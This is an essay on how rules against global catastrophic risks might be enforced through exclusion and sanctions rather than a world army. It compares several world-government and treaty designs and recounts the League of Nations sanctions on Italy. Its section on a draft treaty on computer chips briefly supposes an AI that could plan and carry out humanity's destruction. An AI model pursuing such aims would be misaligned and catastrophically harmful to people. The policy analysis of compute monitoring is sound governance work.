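# Enforcing Global Catastrophic-Risk Rules Without a World Army or Police

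## How law can be enforced without police

International law is the set of rules that states accept in their dealings with one another, mostly by treaty. Police and prisons enforce the law inside a country. Between countries there are courts and many treaty organisations, but there is no world police force, and the United Nations has no army of its own. This matters little for many treaties, because a breach does limited damage and the injured state can retaliate, but it matters much more when a single breach could kill people on every continent. Some proposals for binding world law on such dangers still give the world body no armed force, and rely instead on excluding violators from trade, finance and shared technical systems.

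Suppose most states have signed a treaty banning work that makes viruses deadlier and more contagious. One member starts a military programme to do this work. Inspectors find evidence of it, other members go to the treaty's court, and the judges order the government to close the laboratory. The government refuses, and the court has no soldiers to send. The outcome now depends on whether the other members can put enough pressure on the government to change its mind before the virus escapes.

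The real law on biological weapons provides for less oversight than this invented treaty. In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, Rhodes and Kemp (2024) surveyed the treaties and organisations that deal with worldwide dangers and found that the convention banning biological weapons had no inspection system and a support staff of three, while the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons had a staff of about 500.

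### Catastrophic risk and world government

Rhodes and Kemp define a global catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly kill a tenth or more of the world's population, which today means over 800 million people. Other definitions set no number. For example, the definition in *Global Catastrophic Risks Report 2026*, a notice from the German disaster-reduction committee DKKV, covers events that could severely affect large numbers of people across several continents or threaten the foundations of civilisation. A death toll can't serve as a legal rule because nobody can measure it beforehand, so treaties have to ban or limit activities, such as building a weapon or altering a virus.

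The term "world government" is even looser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes it as the idea of all humankind united under one political authority, which leaves open how much that authority controls. Read broadly, the term covers any body whose decisions bind all states, or all members of a coalition open to all states, on at least some matters. Arrangements of very different strength fit that description, and they differ mostly in who controls the weapons.

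In a world state, a central authority would enforce the law. Alexander Wendt, in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining a state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence within a society. A world state would hold that monopoly for the whole planet. States would no longer regard one another as physical threats, they would treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and a common authority would make binding decisions about the use of force. Governments would lose the right to decide for themselves whom to fight, but national armies could survive and carry out operations on the centre's behalf. Wendt (2015), in *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, adds that taxation, schooling and culture could stay with the separate countries.

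A limited federation has powers only over world affairs, but it may well be more heavily armed than Wendt's world state. For example, the World Federalist Movement's *Montreux Declaration (23 August 1947)* called for supranational armed forces and for members to keep only the forces they needed for internal policing. The federation would also raise its own revenue, own all atomic development, and enforce its law directly on individuals.

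The members of a treaty coalition keep their armies, but they accept the decisions of a common court or council on a few listed activities and promise in advance to penalise whoever defies it. The virus treaty is one example. Not everyone would call this world government. The international lawyer Richard Falk, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, includes the general disarmament of states in his minimum definition of the term.

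### Force and exclusion

Legal theorists have long disputed whether a court without soldiers can make law. In 1832 the English jurist John Austin argued that laws are commands backed by a sovereign's threats. Nations have no sovereign above them, so Austin considered the rules between them law only "improperly so called". H.L.A. Hart, the twentieth-century legal philosopher, showed that this theory fails even for domestic law. Legislators pass acts that bind themselves, which a command to others cannot do, and constitutions limit the highest powers in the state.

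Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, think that a version of Austin's objection survives Hart. A critic can drop Austin's sovereign and still insist that real law needs officials of the legal system who can enforce it with physical force. Many defenders of international law reply that law needs no enforcement. Hathaway and Shapiro grant for the sake of argument that it does, and dispute the critic's view of enforcement instead. A legal rule, they say, is the start of an enforcement chain. For example, a city bans parking by a fire hydrant, tickets drivers who park there, and impounds their cars if they don't pay. The critic assumes that every such chain must include an official using force. But people outside the system can also enforce rules, and enforcement can work by denying rule-breakers the benefits of cooperation and membership, which Hathaway and Shapiro call outcasting.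 There are therefore four ways to enforce a rule, depending on whether the enforcers are inside or outside the system and whether they use force or outcasting.

| | The system's own officials act | Outsiders act |
|---|---|---|
| **By force** | Police arrest an offender | States fight with the Security Council's approval, as in Korea in 1950 |
| **By exclusion** | The World Health Organization suspends the vote of a member that has not paid its dues | States withdraw trade benefits after a World Trade Organization ruling |

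They place most enforcement of international law in the bottom right-hand corner. They use two medieval legal systems to show that this kind of enforcement is not a modern stopgap.

Iceland set up a national assembly, the Allthing, in 930, and governed itself until it submitted to Norway in 1262–64. In that period it had legislators, several levels of court, and a Lawspeaker who recited a third of the laws from memory each year, but no king, army, sheriff or public prosecutor. Victims had to bring cases themselves. The court fined petty offenders three marks. A defendant who did not pay became a lesser outlaw, banished for three years and stripped of property, part of which went to the plaintiff. A lesser outlaw who stayed in the country became a full outlaw, exiled for life, whom anyone could kill with impunity. Outlawry was frightening because few people could survive alone on the island,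 and anyone who sheltered an outlaw risked being outlawed too.

The Catholic Church of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries had an elaborate hierarchy of courts but forbade itself most physical punishment. Its chief sanction was excommunication. In the minor form, the clergy withheld the sacraments. In the major form, the laity had to join in, and nobody could talk, eat or do business with the offender. Church courts normally had to give a warning, a hearing, written reasons and a right of appeal. For heresy and violent assault on a cleric, however, excommunication was automatic, without any trial, on the fiction that everyone had already been warned. Only the papal court could lift these automatic excommunications, unless the offender was in danger of dying.

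Neither system was free of violence, which limits what they can teach someone designing an unarmed world court. In Iceland, the successful prosecutor had a duty to kill a full outlaw, so enforcement ultimately relied on private force. The Church could pass a stubborn offender to the secular ruler. In England, after forty days of excommunication, a bishop could ask the royal chancery for a writ, and the sheriff would imprison the offender. In France, Louis IX refused such requests. Hathaway and Shapiro point out that this recourse existed only in some countries and only from the thirteenth century, and conclude that a legal system can do without violence altogether. This is a fair answer to the question of what counts as law, but it does not show how often exclusion alone stopped a determined offender. There were also signs that overuse weakened excommunication. One French provincial estate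 complained that the Church used it so freely that most of the population was excommunicate.

### What exclusion needs in order to work

Exclusion hurts only those who value what they lose. Hathaway and Shapiro give the example of Burma under its military junta, which was already so isolated when they wrote that other states had little left to withdraw. An excluded state loses more when more states take part, so a scheme may need a minimum number of members before it works at all. Someone must also detect the breach. Treaty rules against dumping oil at sea were long hard to enforce because inspectors could not trace a slick to a particular ship, and a virus laboratory would probably be even harder to detect than a slick.

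Catastrophic risk adds another difficulty, because members of the virus treaty cannot withhold its main benefit, safety from engineered disease, from one country. If nobody releases a virus, the violator is as safe as everyone else. It would also make no sense for the others to retaliate by starting their own virus programmes. The penalty therefore has to come from another field. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, members can respond to a breach with trade restrictions rather than by copying it, which would only damage the ozone layer further.

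Some exclusions work only if the outcast cooperates. Under the main treaty on pollution from ships, a port state can forbid an unsafe tanker to sail, but if the crew sails anyway, the port needs force to hold the ship. A boycott doesn't need the outcast's cooperation, because the boycotting states carry it out themselves. In the virus case, members can stop trading with the violator without setting foot there, but its own government has to close the laboratory, and the boycott can only give that government a reason to do so.

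In Opinio Juris' *Comment on Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro Outcasting*, the EU law scholar Miguel Maduro disagrees with Hathaway and Shapiro, arguing that exclusion gets its power from interdependence. States already affect one another so heavily that staying out of their common arrangements harms them. The disagreement has consequences for sovereignty. Summarizing their article in Opinio Juris' *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro maintain that international law can take away only the benefits it has itself created, so states that refuse to join are merely "voluntary outcasts". Maduro's account seems to fit penalties borrowed from another field better. A country that loses its export markets over a virus laboratory, for example, loses something the virus treaty never gave it. If Maduro is right, exclusion will also grow stronger as economies become more interdependent, regardless of changes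 in the law.

Maduro thinks few people would want to live in a country that replaced its police with outcasting, even if the system worked, because the law would affect people unequally. Hathaway and Shapiro concede that much of this applies to states. The more a country contributes to the common benefits, the more the other members lose by expelling it, and the more tempted they are to ignore its violations. If the virus laboratory is in a large economy, they will feel that temptation when enforcement matters most.

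### Why leave out the army

One reason not to remedy these weaknesses with an army is fear of what it might become. In *Perpetual Peace*, Kant warned that a single monarchy over all nations would be a soulless despotism "on the graveyard of freedom" and would then collapse into anarchy, since laws lose their force as the territory grows. He looked for peace in a balance between vigorous, competing powers. Although his ultimate ideal was still a world republic, he settled for a federation of free states without the powers of a state.

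The legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, makes a modern version of the argument. People who live under a bad government can sometimes emigrate, but nobody could emigrate from a world state. Free rivals have also helped to bring down totalitarian regimes, by war in the case of Nazi Germany and by example in the Soviet bloc, and a global tyranny would have no rivals. Somin supposes, purely as an illustration, that a democratic world government has a 1 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship in any given year. The risk over a century would then be about 63 percent. Somin mistakenly puts it at 37 percent, which is the chance that democracy survives (0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times), and so understates the case. Somin actually guesses that the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two of a world government forming is "far less than 50 percent", but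 still considers that high enough to worry about.

Leaving out a central army partly answers this concern, because members that keep their own forces can leave a coalition that turns oppressive, or resist it. But they would still depend on its goodwill for trade and finance, and a body that can cut any country off from the world economy can do harm without an army. Somin extends the warning to strong forms of global governance that stop short of a world state.

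Another reason is that governments will not hand over the weapons. The UN Charter of 1945 provided for members to place forces at the Security Council's disposal by special agreement, but Hathaway and Shapiro reported in 2011 that no state had signed one. The Soviet Union dismissed Western plans for a world federation as attempts to impose American capitalism. Wendt believes that a world state will eventually form, but he accepts that control over the use of force is the part of sovereignty states are least willing to give up. He observes that even European Union members have pooled far less of it than of their economic powers.

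A police officer can arrest an armed suspect because the police are stronger and will survive the encounter, but a world army that marched on a nuclear state could set off the catastrophe it existed to prevent. Mutual deterrence also makes life without a common authority bearable for nuclear states, so they may prefer a stand-off to surrendering sovereignty, as Wendt notes of the Cold War. Wendt nevertheless concludes that any arrangement short of a world state will remain unstable as long as great powers can use violence without answering to anyone. Others go further and hold that only superior force can restrain such powers.

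### The working parts

A scheme without an army has to rely on a sequence of other devices. In the virus case, the first is an emergency measure, a temporary order to suspend the suspected work while the facts are in dispute. Next, a court or council has to find that a breach has occurred. That finding triggers an automatic penalty unless someone acts to stop it, so members don't need to make a new political decision when some of them would rather avoid one. The penalty may cut off trade and finance. It may also be an interoperability cut-off, which removes the state or its firms from systems that work only when others connect to them, such as payment messaging or air traffic.

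A coalition's penalties take effect only if its members carry them out. Each member therefore accepts in advance a duty to take part, so that none can keep the rules itself but leave the costly punishing to others. National courts, customs offices and treasuries must then freeze the violator's accounts and refuse its cargoes. The coalition must also deal with non-members, which never consented to its penalties and may buy what the violator can no longer sell elsewhere. The violator may still refuse to comply, and if it has nuclear weapons or can manage without its neighbours, the coalition has no further means of enforcement.

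## What the proposals would put in place of a world army

Published proposals combine these parts in different ways. The classic plans for world government gave the central authority an army and disarmed everyone else. Later designs leave armies with the states and use other means to make governments obey, such as access to a large common market, severe economic sanctions, a suspension clause in ordinary treaties, or control over computer chips. Most of these designs still allow someone to use force, so they reduce the need for a world army but don't rule out war.

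### Plans that keep a world force

The best-known older plan is *World Peace through World Law*, a 1958 book in which the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn redrafted the UN Charter. Baratta, in *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, calls it minimalist because the new UN would deal with war and leave most other problems alone. Voters around the world would elect the General Assembly, which would take over responsibility for peace. The Security Council would disappear along with its veto, and an Executive Council would carry out the Assembly's laws. States would scrap their armed forces in stages over ten years, leaving a UN Peace Force as the only armed body. Johnstone (2020), in *Why We Need an International Standing Civilian Protection Service*, gives its planned size as 200,000 to 600,000. The UN could impose economic sanctions on a state that defied it and, if those failed, send in the Peace Force.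 World courts could try individuals, including heads of government.

Clark and Sohn insisted on complete disarmament because, they argued, if states kept even a tenth of the weapons they had in 1960, nobody could maintain a world police force strong enough to deal with aggression or revolt (quoted in Yunker 2015, *New Thinking on an Old Dream*). A single great power could therefore defeat the plan by refusing to disarm. Baratta recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union did once agree on something similar. Their McCloy-Zorin agreement of September 1961 provided for disarmament in stages, inspections that no state could veto, and a UN peace force. The Cuban missile crisis and the Vietnam War then drew attention away from it, and the two countries went on deploying intercontinental missiles.

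*A Constitution for a Federal World Government* (Schwartzberg, 2018), first drafted in 1955, gives economic penalties a larger role, although the federation would also have land, sea and air forces. Members would keep only militias for internal security, with no nuclear, chemical or bacteriological weapons. The federation could put tariffs on goods from non-members, but it would have to exempt any country that charged no tariffs on the federation's goods. The tariff therefore rewards free trade more than safety, since a non-member with a dangerous virus laboratory could avoid it by dropping its tariffs on those goods.

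Under Schwartzberg's procedure for punishing a lawbreaker, the World Court, or a Legal Commission if there is no court case, first declares a breach. The eleven-member Executive Council can then recommend sanctions by a two-thirds majority, and the Legislative Assembly votes on them. To expel a member, the Assembly needs a finding by the Court and a two-thirds vote of its own. Any country with a tenth of the Assembly's votes has an automatic seat on the Council, so a large violator would help to decide its own punishment. The only automatic penalty is for unpaid taxes. A member that fails to pay in full for two years running loses votes in proportion to its debt, unless the Assembly decides that the failure was beyond its control.

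### A federation that lets its members leave

Yunker, an economist, thinks the older plans were unpopular because people feared tyranny. Poor countries would have had most of the votes in the world legislature and could have taxed the rich ones heavily. The rich countries, disarmed and forbidden to secede, could not have escaped. Yunker's alternative, the Federal Union of Democratic Nations, would give every member the permanent right to withdraw and to keep any weapons it wanted, including nuclear ones.

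The Union would levy taxes and make binding laws, but countries would keep control of everything that did not greatly affect the welfare of other members. An elected chamber of about 200 representatives would count every vote twice, once by the population of each district and once by the revenue it contributed. A law would need a majority, perhaps 60 percent, on both counts. Schwartzberg also uses population and ability to pay, but adds them together in a single total of a thousand votes, so a country can make up for a low score on one measure with a high score on the other. Yunker's voting rule would let the rich countries and the populous poor ones each block action against a violator.

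Yunker's proposal includes a world army. The Union would command a standing Security Force about the size of the French or British military, with its own nuclear weapons. Members' forces would formally belong to the Security Force and wear the same uniform. But the Union would not fight a civil war to stop a member from leaving, and Yunker accepts that this departs from the usual definition of a state.

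Yunker counts on the benefits of membership to hold the Union together. A large investment programme would pay for machinery, training and infrastructure in poor countries. Once enough countries had joined, he expects the prospect of free trade in a large and prosperous area to draw in most of the others, as it drew Britain into what became the European Union. He was writing in 2015, and Britain voted to leave the following year, so the example now also shows that a country may give up privileged access to a large market for the sake of its sovereignty.

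These rules protect members from the Union much better than from one another. A member that wanted to run a forbidden virus programme could leave, keep its army and carry on. Yunker sets out no penalties for a member that stays and disobeys. He concedes that the limits would make the Union less effective in the short run, and treats general disarmament as a goal for later decades.

### Economic sanctions against nuclear powers

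The historian Michael Bess would rely more on sanctions. In *Introduction* (2022), he argues that attempts to control dangerous technologies have failed because each country fears that a rival will develop them first. In *Planet in Peril* (2022), he proposes turning the United Nations, in small steps over more than a century, into a body that could manage climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and advanced AI. He would enlarge the Security Council, abolish its veto, and give countries votes in proportion to their population and economic power. National governments would still run most of people's affairs, and the UN would coordinate only global matters such as military security, the climate and dangerous technologies.

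Under the system described in *Collective Military Security and Economic Sanctions* (Bess, 2022), countries would keep armies and organise their security collectively. Bess considers it impossible to coerce a nuclear-armed great power by direct military action, so he concludes that the system would need an especially strong set of economic sanctions. If a great power egregiously broke international law, the sanctions would be meant to persuade its leaders that they would lose far more than they gained by carrying on. In extreme cases, sanctions could damage the economy so badly that the country's own citizens would change the regime. If the system kept the peace for many decades, states could begin to shrink their standing armies and spend the savings on poverty and the climate.

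Here sanctions take over the hardest job earlier planners gave to a world army, and it is doubtful that sanctions can do it. A government that fears its own overthrow has little reason to compromise. If sanctions brought down a nuclear-armed state, nobody could be sure who would control its weapons afterwards.

The voting reform matters as much as the sanctions. The five permanent members of the Security Council all have nuclear weapons, and each can veto sanctions against itself. Abolishing the veto would end that protection, but amending the Charter requires the consent of all five. Bess also wants the world legislature to require a large majority for major action so that no faction can capture it, but this would give a great power and its allies another chance to block a penalty.

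Bess points to the Cold War to show that democracies and dictatorships can live under common rules. The United States and the Soviet Union gradually worked out tacit rules for dealing with each other, and in the 1980s they accepted limited inspections of each other's military sites. This is good evidence that rivals can agree to inspections, but weaker evidence that they would accept the sanctions Bess proposes, because neither superpower agreed to let other countries punish it. *Planet in Peril* also lists ways the plan could fail, including a gridlocked legislature, the capture of the world government by one nation or bloc, and a planetary civil war.

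### A penalty clause in ordinary treaties

In 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, Manfred Kohler, the founder of the Regulatory Institute, proposed two legal devices that one large country could start by itself. He described them in *The Need for Global Protections Against Existential Risks*, published in The Regulatory Review.

One proposal is a new treaty on existential risks, by which Kohler means threats to all human life. A panel of experts or government representatives would decide by a qualified majority which of these risks are urgent. A risk is urgent if the cost of reducing it is rising quickly or if it is about to become unmanageable. Each member would have to counter urgent risks on its own territory and ask other members for help if it could not cope alone. If it refused, the others could take "all necessary lawful forms of action" to compel it.

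The offence in Kohler's treaty is a failure to act. A government with no weapons programme would still break the treaty if it neglected to contain a deadly outbreak or refused foreign help out of pride. Kohler considers biological risks especially important because one state's inaction can make an epidemic far more expensive for everyone else to fight, or impossible to stop.

Existing law is an obstacle to such a treaty. If its members wanted to raise tariffs on the negligent government, a trade agreement may already forbid it, and a new treaty cannot override an older one unless all the parties to the older one agree. Kohler's other device, the "existential risk sanction clause", would change the older agreements. Whenever states amended an agreement on any subject, they would add a clause allowing them to suspend their obligations towards a party that failed to act against an urgent existential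 risk. They would also reopen the most important agreements to add it. If some parties refused the clause, the rest would rescind the agreement and conclude a new one without them.

If a trade agreement and an aviation agreement contained the clause, for example, the other parties could lawfully withdraw tariff concessions and landing rights from an uncooperative state. The clause would give a treaty on catastrophic risk the penalties it needs from other fields. Kohler thinks one major power could spread the clause through its own treaties. Each new treaty with the clause would add to what an uncooperative state could lose, so the clause might deter states even before the treaty on existential risks took effect.

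It is less clear who would decide that a state had failed to act. The expert panel is part of the new treaty, so until that treaty existed, each government would presumably judge its partners for itself and could use the clause as an excuse to drop an inconvenient obligation. The clause also allows suspension but does not require it, so a rich violator's partners could each leave the sacrifice to the others. Refounding a treaty without the states that reject the clause would put little pressure on states that do not need the treaty.

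### Control over computer chips

The most detailed of the recent designs covers only one risk, artificial superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can reliably predict what a new system will be able to do before it exists, the treaty limits how much computing developers may use to train one.

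The treaty bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That limit is below the 3 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the front of the field in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no permission.

To enforce these limits, the coalition has to know where the chips are. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so a single small hidden cluster would be little use to a violator. New chips are easier to track because their supply chain has several chokepoints. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the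 most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines they require.

Computing limits alone would not work for long. Better algorithms have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take just over 10²² in four years, which is about where monitoring begins. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. They say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no way to avoid it here.

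An Executive Council would govern the coalition, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body would track the chips, check how their owners use them and propose changes to the limits. When delay would be dangerous, its director could change some limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The Council would decide by consensus, and each of its members could veto the technical body's decisions.

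Penalties rise in steps. After a complaint and a few days for explanations, the Council can find that a member has broken the treaty. It can then order closer monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, or call for sanctions. The draft permits force as a last resort, normally after trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans. The draft's consensus rule leaves a serious gap, because the Council could not find the United States or China in breach without the accused country's own agreement. The other country would then have to rely on its own sanctions or, ultimately, its own armed forces.

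Non-members would face restrictions even if they had broken no rule. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them, and would also control sales of other advanced chips. Countries would have a reason to join, because members could own AI chips under supervision. A member could withdraw on twelve months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Yunker's Union would let a departing member keep its nuclear arsenal, whereas Scher and colleagues want a departing member to leave without the means to build what the treaty forbids. They cite North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept developing weapons despite UN sanctions.

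### The designs compared

Schwartzberg's constitution appears in the table as an example of the older type, with a world force and disarmed members.

| | Schwartzberg | Yunker | Bess | The Regulatory Review (Kohler) | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What counts as a breach** | Breaking federal or international law | Breaking Union law | Egregious violations of international law | Failing to act against an urgent existential risk | Oversized training runs, undeclared chip clusters, banned research |
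| **Who decides** | World Court or Legal Commission declares the breach; Council and Assembly choose the response | Elected chamber makes the law; High Court is the judicial branch | Reformed UN with weighted votes and no veto | Panel identifies the risk; nobody is named to judge the failure | Executive Council, by consensus |
| **Penalties** | Sanctions, expulsion, police action | None set out | Severe economic sanctions, up to forcing a change of regime | Suspension of obligations under other treaties | Closer monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions |
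| **Automatic?** | Only the loss of votes for unpaid taxes | No | Probably not; major action needs a large majority | No; each party may choose | Penalties no; refusal of chips to non-members is the default |
| **What members owe** | Taxes, disarmament, application of federal law | Taxes and obedience to Union law while they remain | Common action on global matters | Action on their own territory; a request for help if they cannot cope | Bans at home, inspections, no obstruction of reasonable measures against outsiders |
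| **Non-members** | Tariffs, unless they charge none themselves | Outside the free-trade area; free to join | Few, if the UN stays near-universal | Left out when others refound a treaty | No AI chips or chipmaking equipment |
| **Is force available?** | Yes, federal forces | Yes, a federal force and national armies | Yes, but not against nuclear-armed great powers | Not under the clause; unclear under the new treaty | Yes, by members, as a last resort |

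None of these designs clearly makes trade or financial sanctions automatic after a finding of breach. The nearest equivalents are Schwartzberg's rule on unpaid taxes and the refusal of chips to non-members. Both are easier to carry out than a general boycott, which needs the cooperation of nearly every trading nation. A federation can cut a debtor's votes without anyone's help, and a handful of exporting countries can withhold chips. Schwartzberg comes closest to requiring cooperation in a boycott, because the federation regulates international commerce and can expel a member that wilfully fails to administer federal law. Scher and colleagues let the Council call for sanctions but do not oblige members to impose them.

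Other well-known plans for world order also keep some armed force. Ranney (2012), in *World Peace Through Law*, traces the idea of replacing war with law to Jeremy Bentham, who in 1789 proposed a common court for Europe and cuts in troops, especially naval forces. These cuts would still leave states armed. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2019), in *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century*, would add an advisory world parliament and let the UN General Assembly make law on a few matters, at first peace and security and the global environment. They also want an international force, and Johnstone notes that they build on Clark and Sohn's model.

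Luis Cabrera, a political theorist whom Yunker quotes, expects regional bodies to hold most of the forces in a future global system, perhaps with a smaller global force for crises. Daniel Deudney, another theorist Yunker quotes, would leave states in place and extend existing arms control to bind them with mutual restraints on nuclear weapons. This would not require a world state that holds the bombs, but states would still be armed, so it falls short of a world without armed enforcement.

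Kohler's sanction clause is the only one of these devices that works entirely by exclusion. It allows states only to stop performing their treaty obligations towards a violator. The treaty he wants alongside it is more ambiguous, because "lawful" action could include military action authorised by the Security Council.

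## Automatic penalties and who decides that a rule was broken

Recent planners have mostly avoided automatic trade sanctions, but the founders of the League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations, wrote them into a treaty in 1919. Members promised to cut off all trade and finance, without needing a vote, with any member that went to war in breach of the treaty. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, they kept only part of this promise, and Italy conquered Ethiopia anyway. Later organisations have tried other triggers for penalties, but governments have found ways around most of them.

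### From accusation to penalty

In the virus case, a penalty depends on an accusation, a finding of fact and a legal decision. Someone also has to decide when the violator has done enough for the penalty to end.

The violator and its allies can interfere at each step. Countries that depend on the violator for trade or protection may not want to accuse it. The violator can keep inspectors out, and its allies can close the body that employs them. In March 2024, for example, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that had since 2009 reported to the UN Security Council on breaches of the North Korea sanctions. The panel closed a month later, though the sanctions stayed in force. Judges can take years to rule, and members may have to pass new laws before their customs officers can stop a shipment. Even when a violator gives in, one of its enemies may be able to keep the penalty in place.

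Each of these obstacles lowers the chance that a violator is punished. Suppose the accusation, the finding of fact, the legal decision and the penalty each have an independent 80 percent chance of going through. The violator then has a 41 percent chance of being penalized (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the treaty makes the penalty certain once the court has ruled, the chance rises to 51 percent, which is still a weak threat.

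A veto can block a penalty that needs a vote to take effect, but if the penalty takes effect unless a vote stops it, a veto can keep it in place. Treaty drafters can choose between these two rules separately for each step, so a scheme may be automatic at one step and still be blocked at another.

### Article 16 of the League Covenant

The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, restricted war but did not ban it. Under UN Geneva's *Covenant of the League of Nations*, members had to take any serious dispute to arbitration, a court or the League's Council, and could not go to war until three months after the ruling or report. They could not attack a state that complied with a ruling, or with a Council report supported by every Council member outside the dispute. If those members were divided, the states in dispute could go to war after the three months.

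Under Article 16, a member that broke these promises had "ipso facto" (by that fact alone) committed an act of war against all the others. The others undertook to cut off all trade and financial relations with it immediately, to forbid their citizens any dealings with its citizens, and to prevent dealings between its citizens and people in every other country, including countries outside the League.

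The Council had a duty to recommend what military forces each member should contribute, but members did not have to send them. The Council could expel the violator only if all its other members agreed. The economic penalty was therefore the only part of Article 16 that took effect without a decision by the Council.

The drafters did not say who would decide whether a member had gone to war in breach of the Covenant, or how the penalty would end. Taylor's *Economic Sanctions and International Security*, a mid-1920s American law review article, lists other questions they left open, such as whether all members had to act at the same time and with equal force. The Council was poorly suited to judge breaches because it normally needed unanimity. If a finding of breach required an ordinary Council decision, a violator with a seat on the Council might claim a vote in its own case.

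### How members took back the decision

The automatic penalty soon alarmed the League's smaller members. Sweden pointed out that a great power under blockade might occupy a small neighbour to protect its trade. The Scandinavian countries wanted the Council to be able to excuse a member from joining a blockade if doing so would seriously endanger it.

Delegates also disagreed about who should decide whether a rule had been broken. As Taylor recounts, Edvard Beneš of Czechoslovakia argued that only the Council could decide, and the Italian delegate thought it dangerous for each state to start a blockade on its own judgement. The Dutch delegate insisted that each state be free to judge for itself, and Britain's H.A.L. Fisher agreed. So did Lord Robert Cecil, who represented South Africa, but he thought members would have a moral duty to act together once the Council told them of a breach.

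The supporters of national judgement won in October 1921, when the League's Assembly adopted nineteen resolutions on Article 16. The Evening Post's *Economic Sanctions* (1935) reprinted them when they became relevant to Italy. The fourth resolution made it "the duty of each member of the League to decide for itself" whether a breach had occurred. Any member could have the Council take up a case urgently. If the Council believed there had been a breach, it would send its reasons to all members, invite them to act, and recommend a starting date and a joint plan.

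The resolutions also let members begin by withdrawing their ambassadors and increase the pressure over time, whereas Article 16 required them to cut all ties immediately. Members were to stop food supplies to civilians only if other measures were clearly inadequate. The Council could recommend that some states delay their sanctions if this helped the common plan or reduced their losses. Members still had a legal duty to punish a breach, but a government could now avoid that duty by saying that no breach had occurred.

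Beneš tried to close this gap in 1924 with the Geneva Protocol. He told the Assembly that a state could escape its obligations if it ignored the Council's recommendations or if the Council failed to reach unanimity. Under the Protocol, members would have had to apply sanctions once the Council called on them to do so. If fighting broke out, a state that had refused peaceful settlement would have counted as the aggressor unless the Council unanimously decided otherwise, so a single objection could no longer have prevented a finding of aggression. Britain rejected the Protocol in March 1925, and it never took effect. The British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, thought it unwise to add to members' obligations when several great powers were outside the League.

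Even the weakened threat worked against small states. According to Mulder's *The economic weapon* (2022), the League stopped a Yugoslav incursion into Albania in 1921 by threatening a blockade, and it ended Greece's border war with Bulgaria in 1925 by giving Greece a similar warning. Neither Yugoslavia nor Greece could have held out for long against the great powers that made the threat. When Italy, itself a great power, quarrelled with Greece over Corfu in 1923, the League left the settlement to a conference of Allied ambassadors, as Taylor notes, and the Council did not have to decide whether Article 16 applied.

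### The sanctions on Italy

The Italian case began in December 1934, long before the invasion, when Italian and Ethiopian troops clashed. Ethiopia appealed to the League, and in June 1935 it asked for neutral observers on its borders, as *The Italian-Ethiopian Dispute and the League of Nations* (1937) recounts. An arbitration commission spent the summer on the original clash. In September a Portuguese delegate warned the Assembly against "spoliation by procedure". Meanwhile, Italy was moving an army through the Suez Canal to its colonies on Ethiopia's borders. Mulder puts the army at nearly 390,000 troops and 100,000 supporting personnel. The League could not yet use Article 16, which applied only after a member had gone to war.

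The League decided quickly. Italy invaded on 3 October 1935, and four days later the president of the Council recorded that fourteen of its members considered Italy to have gone to war in breach of the Covenant. The Italian delegate asked for more time, but the president refused. The League avoided the unanimity rule because the 1921 resolutions let each state judge for itself. The president only had to record what the fourteen members thought, so Italy's objection did not count as a veto. Fifty members of the Assembly then supported the finding.

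A committee of these states drew up the sanctions between 11 and 19 October. The text is in the Irish Statute Book's *Proposals Adopted by the Co-ordination Committee*, a schedule to the Irish law that put them into effect. Members would stop selling arms to Italy and lift any restrictions on arms for Ethiopia. They would refuse loans and credit to the Italian government and Italian firms. They would ban all imports from Italy except gold and silver, and stop exporting to it rubber, tin, aluminium, iron ore, scrap iron, several metals used in alloys, and transport animals such as mules and camels. Members would also support one another against losses. The sanctions began on 18 November, more than six weeks after the invasion.

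The list of goods that League members could not sell to Italy included mules but left out oil, coal, steel, pig iron, copper and cotton, so members could still supply fuel for Italy's trucks. TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia* gives the official reason, which was that Italy could buy the omitted goods from countries outside the League, especially the United States. The committee discussed adding oil, coal, iron and steel on 2 November, put off the decision, and dropped the idea in January. Britain's foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, proposed an oil embargo again on 2 March 1936, but opponents in the British and French cabinets blocked it, according to Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*.

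Britain and France also kept the Suez Canal open to Italian ships. The British Admiralty thought that closing it and blockading Italy would defeat Mussolini, but neither government would risk the war that might follow. An 1888 treaty guaranteed passage through the canal in war as well as peace, which gave both governments a legal reason to keep it open.

### What happened to Italian trade

The sanctions were supposed to work mainly through the ban on Italian goods. If Italy could not sell its goods abroad, it would have to pay for the war out of its gold and foreign currency, which would eventually run out. A CIA-published review of Mulder's book calls this the "Treasury way" of applying pressure, as opposed to the "Admiralty way", a naval blockade of imports.

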